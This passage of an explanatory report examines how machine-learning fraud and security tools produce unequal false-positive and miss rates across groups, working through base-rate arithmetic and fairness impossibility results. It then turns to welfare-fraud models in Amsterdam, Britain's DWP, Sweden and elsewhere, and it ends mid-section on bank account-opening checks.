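# Unequal error rates in machine-learning security tools and the harm they cause

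## What do these tools do, and how are their mistakes counted?

Banks, benefit agencies, employers and online platforms use statistical models to check people, payments, accounts and posts for signs of wrongdoing. Most of these models are built with machine learning, so they rely on patterns learned from past data instead of rules written by a person. They make two kinds of mistake, flagging people who have done nothing wrong and missing people who have. Either kind can affect some groups, such as young people or foreign nationals, more than others. A fairness audit measures how much a system's decisions or errors differ between groups.

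The tools fall into four broad kinds. Fraud detection scores payments, benefit claims or applications by how closely they resemble earlier fraud. Anomaly detection looks for unusual activity, generally without labelled examples of wrongdoing. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes it as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. Insider-threat scoring ranks an organisation's own staff by the risk that they will leak data or sabotage systems, using data such as log-in times and file downloads. Content moderation tools judge whether posts, images or accounts break a platform's rules.

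All four work in much the same way. The model takes in data and returns a score. If the score is above a threshold set by the operator, the tool produces a flag, which is a decision to single out a person, payment, account or post for checking or action. A human reviewer may then look at the case before the operator acts. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a tool like this on requests for advances, which support people until their first payment of the benefit Universal Credit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the tool, the model uses live claim data to estimate the probability of fraud, and a member of staff reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The reviewer does not see the score, and DWP mixes in a control group of other requests so that a referral does not by itself signal suspicion. Other operators skip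 the review and automatically block a payment or take down a post when the score is high.

The operator chooses the threshold. At a lower threshold, the tool catches more wrongdoing but also flags more innocent people.

### Counting the mistakes

A hypothetical benefit agency has 100,000 claimants. Group A has 80,000 people, 1% of whom are committing fraud, and Group B has 20,000, 2% of whom are. The true share of wrongdoers in a group is its base rate. The agency's tool catches 80% of the fraud in each group and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent people in each.

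Each claimant falls into one of four groups. A fraudster is a true positive if the tool flags them and a false negative if it doesn't. An innocent person is a false positive if the tool flags them and a true negative if it doesn't. Statisticians call the table of these counts a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, committing fraud | 640 | 160 | 800 |
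| Group A, innocent | 3,960 | 75,240 | 79,200 |
| Group B, committing fraud | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Group B, innocent | 980 | 18,620 | 19,600 |

The rest is division, and the thing to watch is the denominator.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | all flags ÷ whole group | 5.75% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ innocent members | 5% | 5% |
| Miss rate | overlooked wrongdoers ÷ all wrongdoers | 20% | 20% |
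| Precision | true positives ÷ all flags | 13.9% | 24.6% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ whole group | 4.95% | 4.9% |

The last measure, the false positive share, is easier to calculate in practice than the false positive rate. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many members of the group are innocent, which nobody knows in real life. The share requires only the size of the group, the number of flags and the outcome of the reviews. When wrongdoing is rare, the two figures are nearly equal because almost everyone in the group is innocent. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) prefers the share for predicting how many false alarms a security team will face, and warns that the two figures diverge on artificial test data. In one dataset that Erbacher cites, 40% of the records were attacks, so the share would be only three fifths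 of the rate.

Security researchers have not been careful with these terms. Erbacher collected published definitions of "false alarm rate" and found formulas for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are false, the miss rate, the average of the false positive and miss rates, and their sum. Applied to group A, these formulas would give the same tool a false alarm rate of 5%, 86%, 20%, 12.5% or 25%, so a percentage reported without its denominator is best ignored. *SoK* (2023), an otherwise careful review of how researchers evaluate intrusion detection in industrial systems, gives the right formula for precision but describes it in words that fit the share of attacks caught.

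Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here. The invented tool gets 94.8% of its decisions right, but a tool that flagged nobody would get 98.8% right, since only 1,200 of the 100,000 claimants are committing fraud. Erbacher considers accuracy irrelevant in security because harmless events are so numerous that they outweigh everything else in the formula.

### Why most flags are false

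In group A, the tool correctly clears 95% of innocent people, yet 86% of its flags are wrong. This happens because there are 99 innocent people for every fraudster, so flagging even 5% of the innocent people produces far more flags than catching most of the fraudsters. People who hear "5% false positives" tend to assume that a flag is about 95% reliable, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

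Axelsson brought the point into computer security with a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms will be real. For two thirds of them to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000. The catch rate matters much less, because at that lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusive records. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

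Two decades later, people were still misjudging how many false alarms a detector would raise. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks with 1% false positives. With one attack per 100 harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The paper's survey covered 30 leading security papers, and 77% of the authors who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy is common in the field. Erbacher calculated the staffing for a network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day. With false positives on 0.37% of data packets, and analysts who can each clear 12 alerts an hour, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. Nobody would run a system that way, and filtering and grouping would remove a great many alerts, but the gap between the analysts needed and those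 available is several orders of magnitude.

A tool with low precision can still be useful. A flagged member of group A is almost 14 times as likely to be committing fraud as a member picked at random, which helps an agency that can only check a few thousand files. But most of the people the tool flags are innocent. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate commands. It reports far more false positives than expected and attributes them to the base rate. It recommends accepting them and having analysts sort through the alerts, because tightening the model further would risk missing real attacks. That is sensible where a false positive takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. It may not be where the person flagged is a claimant waiting for rent money, because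 the mistake also harms the claimant.

### Why the measures cannot all agree

The same arithmetic causes trouble when an auditor compares groups, because measures from the same confusion matrix can support different conclusions. The invented tool's flag rate is 6.5% in group B and 5.75% in group A, which suggests bias against B. Its precision suggests the opposite, because its flags are right more often in B, as if flagging someone there required stronger evidence. Its false positive and miss rates are the same in both groups.

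Suppose the agency wants a flag to be equally likely to be correct in both groups. It could lower B's precision to A's 13.9% while still catching the same 320 fraudsters in B, but the tool would have to flag 1,980 innocent people there instead of 980, raising B's false positive rate from 5% to about 10.1%. The agency could instead raise A's precision to B's, which would take a model good enough to cut A's false positive rate to about 2.5%. Innocent people in B would still be twice as likely to be flagged as innocent people in A.

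This follows from a short identity. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the share of wrongdoers whom the tool catches (one minus the miss rate). False positives make up (1 − p) × FPR of the group and true positives make up p × TPR, so the ratio of false flags to true ones is

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR].

Precision is the true share of all flags, so the same ratio must also equal (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives

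FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

If precision and the catch rate are the same in two groups, the last two terms are equal, so the false positive rates must differ by exactly the ratio of p / (1 − p) in one group to p / (1 − p) in the other. For base rates of 1% and 2%, that ratio is 2.02. An agency that keeps precision equal can equalize the false positive rates only by letting the miss rates differ. For example, B could keep its 5% false positive rate at A's precision if the tool caught only 39.6% of B's fraud.

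Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. An earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and miss rates of 28% and 48%. Putting those figures into the identity gives precision of roughly 62% and 59%, so both sides had calculated correctly.

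*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3, for example, are wrongdoers. The second is that wrongdoers have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that innocent people have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

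The proof uses the average score of wrongdoers, s₁, and the average score of innocent people, s₀, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that the gap in base rates equals that same gap multiplied by (s₁ − s₀). If the base rates differ, s₁ − s₀ must be 1, so every wrongdoer scores 1 and every innocent person scores 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of human investigators as much as to a model.

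When base rates differ between two groups, a useful tool also cannot have both equal error rates and equal flag rates. If the error rates are equal, the flag rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). That difference is zero only if the tool flags the innocent as often as the guilty, which makes it no better than chance, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) considers three notions of fairness for scores: equal distributions overall, equal distributions among people with the same true outcome, and equal meaning of a given score. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of them.

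### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out exact equality on all measures at once, but it does not show that any particular gap is unavoidable. An operator who cites it to defend a tool should have to show that the tool is already about as good as it can be.

Suppose the invented tool were worse in group B, catching only 60% of the fraud and wrongly flagging 12% of the innocent, which would give it a precision of 9.3% there. Group B would then do worse than A on false positives, misses and precision. The difference in base rates would explain none of this, because a higher base rate by itself raises precision. Better data on group B might yield a model that catches 80% of its fraud and wrongly flags 9% of its innocent members. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 7 points to 4, the gap in miss rates from 20 points to zero, and the gap in precision from 4.7 points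 to 1.4.

Making a tool more accurate can also reduce the number of innocent people flagged when the ratio between two groups' error rates stays the same. Suppose a tool caught 90% of fraud and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people in group A. For its precision to be equal in both groups, it would still have to flag 2% of innocent people in group B. That would be 396 people, compared with 1,980 before.

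Researchers disagree somewhat about how much it helps to accept approximate rather than exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet their conditions only in a situation near one of the two exceptions. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of error rates and precision that stay within a given tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points on each measure, they found many workable combinations, even where base rates differed by up to 20 points. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed a method of adjusting a finished model's output that improved several fairness measures at once with little loss of performance.

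These results are encouraging for exams and loans, but less so for fraud. Bell and colleagues found the most room to meet the constraints where base rates are near 50% and precision is high, and fraud tools tend to have neither. In their tests on real data, one outcome in a Ukrainian school examination occurred among 4.3% of female and 10.7% of male candidates, and no list length met all the constraints. A tolerance in percentage points also allows large relative differences when the rates themselves are small. The equal-precision version of the invented tool, with false positive rates of 5% and 10.1%, exceeds a five-point tolerance by only 0.1 points, although it doubles the risk to innocent people in group B. Ratios seem better for rare events. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment of its advances tool, uses them and treats a ratio between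 groups outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

The theorem also does not determine which measure to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a computed example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which equalising the error rates cuts precision in the lower-rate group from 68.5% to 53.9% and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what a flag does. The book suggests that equal miss rates may matter most when a flag only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates when it puts someone in detention. The consequences of security flags range from a second look to something close to detention. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a tool can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another, so passing on the chosen measures does not show that a tool is fair by every measure.

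The theorem also assumes that base rates are fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) instead let people decide whether to break the rules based on the consequences of being flagged. An authority could then adjust penalties until both groups offend at the same rate, which would remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision. However, the same decision may then carry different consequences in different groups, which many people would find at least as unfair. Adjusting penalties also works only if people change their behavior rather than disguise it, because disguise leaves the base rates, and therefore the conflict, unchanged.

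### How security differs from lending and hiring

Disguise is common in security. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes professional fraudsters who, once a detection system has learned their methods, keep introducing new ones until it starts to miss them again. Much of the thinking about fairness audits developed around tests, courts, loans and jobs, where the people being scored may polish an application but mostly do not make a living from defeating the score.

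The base rate p, a stipulated value in the worked example, is also unknown in most security settings. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and estimates that fraud and error came to between £0 and £60 million, or 0% to 7.5% of the money. The identity gives very different results at the two ends of that range.

A label is the recorded answer ("fraud" or "not fraud") that developers use to train a model and auditors use to judge it. A lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but Arp and colleagues note that reliable labels are typically unavailable for many security problems. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) points to late verification and to selective labels, which arise because investigators learn the truth only about the cases they choose to open. The invented agency would have the same difficulty. Its 240 overlooked fraudsters would be recorded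 as honest claimants, and anyone a reviewer turned down by mistake would be recorded as a fraudster.

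## Which groups do benefit-fraud models wrongly suspect?

Foreign nationals come up most often, but the groups differ from one system to the next and can change within a single system. The first version of a model built in Amsterdam wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants without Dutch nationality, while the corrected version wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch nationals. Britain's model for benefit advances flags non-UK nationals and people aged 55 to 65 more than twice as often as their comparison groups. A Swedish model flagged too many women, migrants and people on low incomes. Much of the measured evidence on fraud tools comes from benefit agencies, because journalists and campaigners can demand a public body's records but not a bank's.

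### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. Dutch officials had already falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also let outsiders check its work. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of tests that the investigative newsroom wrote and city staff ran on the real data.

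The model estimated whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that covered honest mistakes as well as deception. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each input affects the score. None of its 15 features recorded gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some might act as proxies for them.

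The training data came from past investigations, which caused two problems. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Investigators also applied the label using their own judgement, and the city admitted that they could interpret it differently. A model trained on such labels can learn the investigators' prejudices along with their expertise.

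The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The first four rows below are Lighthouse's figures for the first model, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
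| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Implied base rate | about 60% | about 47% |
| Implied miss rate | about 41% | about 56% |

The base rates come from dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate, which gives the proportion of innocent applicants. This was 40% for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 ÷ 43.88) and 53% for Dutch applicants (13.70 ÷ 25.86). The remaining 60% and 47%, respectively, counted as investigation-worthy.

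An innocent non-Dutch applicant was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one, yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A critic of the model could cite the first finding and a defender the second, as ProPublica and Northpointe did over COMPAS. Most of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates, which were 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. With those base rates, a model with the same precision and miss rate in both groups would still have a false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

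That defence depends on the labels being accurate. The data don't rule out that investigators were mistaken about one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants whose flags they confirmed. If they were, and they made no such mistakes about Dutch applicants, the share of wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33% to 40%, slightly above the Dutch figure, and the model would look worse for them on both measures.

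The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that unwarranted investigations do harm and that this burden should fall evenly across groups, whereas the share of flags that are wrong mainly measures the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but in this dataset it helps non-Dutch applicants less than it seems to. A smaller proportion of them were innocent, so cutting their false positive share to the Dutch 13.70% would still leave innocent non-Dutch applicants with a false positive rate of 34%, against 26% for innocent Dutch applicants. Among ordinary applicants, the false positive share and the false positive rate would be nearly equal.

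The gap was wider by nationality. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly selected as people with a Western one. Caseworkers in the existing manual process had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and they appeared to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to improve on.

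### The correction and the pilot

The city tried to fix the nationality gap by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts while the model is learning. Among cases that had merited investigation, the city gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to applicants with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation. This made the model less likely to learn to associate features common among non-Western applicants with suspicion.

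Reweighting by nationality gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially, as expected when base rates are unequal. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too, which the theorem does not require. The city had tried to correct only for nationality.

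From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also failed at its main purpose, because investigations mostly went up instead of down and were barely more likely than before to find a problem.

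Lighthouse concluded that the threshold was too low, which explains the excess of flags, because investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. As a rough calculation, suppose the scores were accurate for data in which half the cases were positive. A score at the threshold of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applicants are investigation-worthy, and nothing else about the cases differs, multiplying the odds by 0.07/0.93 brings them down to about 0.1 to 1. An applicant at the threshold then has roughly a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy, rather than 56%.

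Raising the threshold could have dealt with that. The reversal is harder to explain, and Lighthouse does not claim to have found its cause. Perhaps the city fitted its correction to one set of past cases, and nationality, the features and the labels were related differently among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since three months of applications in one city will include few wrongly flagged people from some groups. The data have other weaknesses. City staff could not exactly reproduce their split of cases into training and test sets, and the results they sent for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in the city's earlier bias report.

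The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, after the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros on it. A council of welfare recipients, which the city had consulted on the design, had sharply criticised the plan. When a model passes a fairness test on past cases, auditors still need to repeat the test on live ones, preferably before a flag can harm anyone.

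### Britain's model for benefit advances

DWP has published less about its advances model than Amsterdam did about Smart Check, but the model has been in live use for years and on a far larger scale. DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment covers requests for Universal Credit advances between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares each group with a comparison group using two ratios, one for flag rates and one for precision. A flag counts as correct if staff then declined the request.

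DWP does not publish the flag rates or the precision behind these ratios, so nobody outside can calculate how many honest people it flags. The two ratios do allow an estimate of how unevenly those flags fall. A group's false positive share is its flag rate times (1 − precision). If the group's relative flag rate is R, its relative precision is k and the comparison group's precision is q, the ratio of the two false positive shares is

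R × (1 − kq) / (1 − q).

For non-UK nationals, R is 2.27 and k is 0.97. The formula gives 2.28 if q is 10% and 2.34 if q is 50%, so the missing value of q hardly affects the result. Non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request flagged that staff then approved. The last column of the table gives the results of the same calculation for the other groups.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative flag rate | Relative precision | Relative false positive share (q from 10% to 50%) |
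|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 to 1.3 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 to 0.9 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 to 4.0 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

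The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the clearest sign of a fault. The model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were correct only slightly more than half as often. A higher rate of fraud in the older group would not by itself explain both results, because it would raise precision as well as the number of flags. DWP accepts that for the older age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". People aged 66 and over were flagged 49.24 times as often as the 35 to 44 group, with relative precision of 0.23. DWP advises caution about this result because they make up only 0.1% of the data and qualify only in unusual circumstances, such as claiming through a younger partner.

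The figures for non-UK nationals are more ambiguous. Their flags were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, which many auditors would take as evidence that the model treats the two groups alike. The same pattern would also be expected if fraudulent requests were more common among people recorded as non-UK nationals. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so those requests would include any from people who falsely claimed to be foreign nationals. Even so, honest foreign nationals are still more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to be wrongly flagged.

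DWP counts a result as good if it shows "consistency", meaning that the two ratios move in the same direction. Couples pass this test because the model flagged them slightly less often than single claimants (a ratio of 0.83), and a flag on a couple was about a quarter as likely to be upheld (0.24). But if more than about 21% of the flags on single claimants were upheld, couples were more likely than single claimants to be wrongly flagged. A sensible test would also take into account the size of the ratios, and couples would fail it.

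Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP measured in the assessment, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questionnaire. DWP did not measure race, sex or disability as the law defines it. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, obtained by the charity Public Law Project, that also found disparities by age, nationality, marital status and disability. DWP said at the time that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

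### What the control group could show

DWP sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, combined "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. The low-risk sample can reveal fraud that the model missed. DWP uses the combined sample to measure performance, and finds that high-risk requests are fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in the sample.

The description can't be taken quite literally, because if half the sample were high-risk requests, the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, and the model could appear at most twice as good as the sample. A figure of 2.9 makes sense if DWP drew the same fraction of each category or weighted the results to match the full population of requests. Either way, the comparison would be with a typical request.

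If that reading is right, we can estimate a rough upper limit on the model's precision. DWP's upper estimate for fraud and error in advances is 7.5% of the money. If the share of requests is similar, the model's precision is at most about 2.9 × 7.5%, or 22%. Staff would then approve at least three quarters of the requests it flags. This estimate is crude because it mixes money with numbers of requests, and official fraud statistics with the decisions of individual staff. DWP could replace it with the real figure at once.

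It could also break down the low-risk sample by age and nationality. That would give estimates of each group's miss rate and base rate, and show whether non-UK nationals are flagged more often because fraud is more common among them or because the model is more likely to flag them at the same level of risk. The published assessment cannot separate these explanations because it compares precision only among flagged requests. A random sample may contain too few cases of a rare offence, but several years of data could be pooled.

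### The department's defence and its critics

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It argued mainly that a person makes every decision. Honest claimants whose requests are flagged wait a median of one day longer than those whose requests no fraud check picked out. If staff decline a request, the claimant can appeal or apply again, and the decision does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim itself. DWP also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

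Human review limits the damage, but its outcomes are also used to measure the model's success, so wrongful refusals count as correct flags. The delay figure covers only approved requests, so it leaves out the people whom staff wrongly refused. It is also a median, so it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and those matter most to people who asked for an advance because they could not wait. DWP's comparison of the model with the earlier process is stronger. According to its transparency record, all Universal Credit claimants once had to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. That requirement placed a heavier total burden on claimants but spread it more evenly.

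The benefits of the model look modest. In a December 2025 letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department's most senior official wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a flag (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is at most around £700 a request. Schofield argued that improvements in fraud controls as a whole had prevented far more. This may well be true, and some of the effect may come from fraudsters who stay away because they expect a check, but it is unclear how much the model contributed. He also wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. If precision were 22% throughout the three years, the model would also have flagged about 25,000 requests that staff approved, and more if precision were lower.

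Critics object to the model on grounds of proportionality and bias. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questions whether the tool is proportionate, given that its savings are small and DWP had justified it by the scale of the fraud. DWP did not say whether the savings had covered the cost of building and running it. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and also reports disparities in several pilot tools. The lower precision for older claimants and the 2.3-fold gap in wrongful flags on non-UK nationals support that description better than unequal flag rates, which would not justify it on their own.

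Amnesty International also argued, in evidence to the committee quoted by Trendall, that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination and then relied on the lack of test results in its own defence. This criticism seems too strong for age and nationality, where DWP did publish unfavourable figures, but fair for race and sex.

Oversight since then has produced little new data. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the model in August 2026 and took no further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. Leaving nationality out of the inputs does not rule out a gap by nationality. Amsterdam's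 model did not use ethnic background and still produced a large one. The IMA also concluded that the European citizens it protects were at no greater risk of disadvantage. This cannot be checked against DWP's published figures, which put all non-UK nationals in one category.

A member of Parliament asked DWP in October 2026 how many claims its models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. The reply is presumably accurate if checking an advance before payment does not count as an investigation, but it does not address the substance of the question. DWP had also promised to assess the model's effectiveness, and the committee has published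 DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on that subject, dated 10 July. The table shows the model's disparities before the promised retraining.

The potential harm is likely to grow. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported that DWP had one machine-learning model in use and four more in development or testing. By November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions. The review programme is much bigger than the checks on advances. The audit office put the programme's savings at £581 million over three years, and reported that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. A better way of choosing claims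 could spare many of the people behind the other 80% a review, but a model with the same faults as the advances model would concentrate the unnecessary reviews on particular groups.

### Sweden's secret model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed a benefit for looking after a sick child. The agency refused nearly all requests for information, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead obtained a dataset from an official inspectorate that supervises the agency. The dataset covered more than 6,000 people the model had flagged in 2017.

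In 2018, the inspectorate had already used the data to conclude that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected that finding and questioned the analysis. The journalists ran their own tests with help from eight academics and found that the model selected too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. Innocent parents in these groups were also more likely to be flagged than other innocent parents. Differences in how often each group made incorrect claims could account for part of both findings, as such differences did for much of the gap in Amsterdam.

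The numbers may be out of date, because the data were seven years old when the journalists published their analysis and the agency may have changed the model since. The agency also estimated fraud without checking whether mistakes were deliberate, and courts rarely found intent to cheat in the few cases that reached them. If similar judgements served as labels, some of the parents the model appeared to flag correctly had only filled in a form wrongly.

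The official in charge of the model, Anders Viseth, argued that being investigated is not a disadvantage, since a human investigator always makes the final decision. DWP makes a milder version of this argument. The argument is much weaker in Sweden, where the agency delayed payments during investigations, which left some parents without money for basic needs. Those parents did not know that a model had been used to select them, so they could hardly challenge the selection. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, during an inspection by Sweden's data protection authority.

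### Systems with less evidence

Rotterdam, France and Denmark also used models to look for benefit fraud, but there are fewer figures on how often those models were wrong. This makes it risky to rank countries by their reported disparities, since Amsterdam and the DWP look bad partly because they measured theirs.

Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's benefit-fraud model targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The model ranked welfare recipients using information that included their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, which is a very direct proxy for migration background. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the newsroom published its investigation.

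France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households for the risk of incorrect payments. It confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024, organisations led by the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

In Denmark, the benefits authority Udbetaling Danmark runs many fraud models. A 2024 Amnesty International investigation objected in particular to one that prioritizes people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The Danish evidence is mostly about the models' design rather than their measured error rates, so it shows that a model can be designed to treat foreign ties as suspicious, but not how many innocent people the authority investigated as a result.

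## Do payment, banking and identity checks fail some customers more often?

Some identity checks fail certain groups more often. In a US government test of five commercial products, one wrongly rejected Black users and users with the darkest skin more often than chance would explain. The evidence on models that score applications and payments is weaker. Researchers at two fraud-software companies have published detailed studies, but one used invented customer groups and the other used artificial payments. These studies show how a gap can arise but don't measure its size at any bank.

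Banks typically use fraud models at two points. When someone applies for an account online, a model checks for signs of a stolen or made-up identity, which a fraudster could use to open the account and spend up to its credit limit. Its inputs include the applicant's device, personal details and behaviour on the site. If the model's fraud score is too high, the bank may refuse the account. When a customer later makes a payment, another model has to score it before it goes through, comparing details such as the amount, place and merchant with the customer's history. The bank uses this score to approve or decline the payment.

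Outsiders rarely see how well these models work, and privacy rules often stop even a bank's own analysts from learning a customer's race or religion. Lenders interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by contrast, said they routinely tested the models that approve and price American loans for discrimination, and were expected to. There is less pressure to test fraud models this way, and the EU's AI Act exempts financial fraud detection from the high-risk rules it applies to credit scoring.

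### Account opening

*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 500,000 real applications made to a large European bank over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. They trained six types of model on the first six months of applications and tested the models on the last two. They compared how much fraud each model caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants, the most the business would accept.

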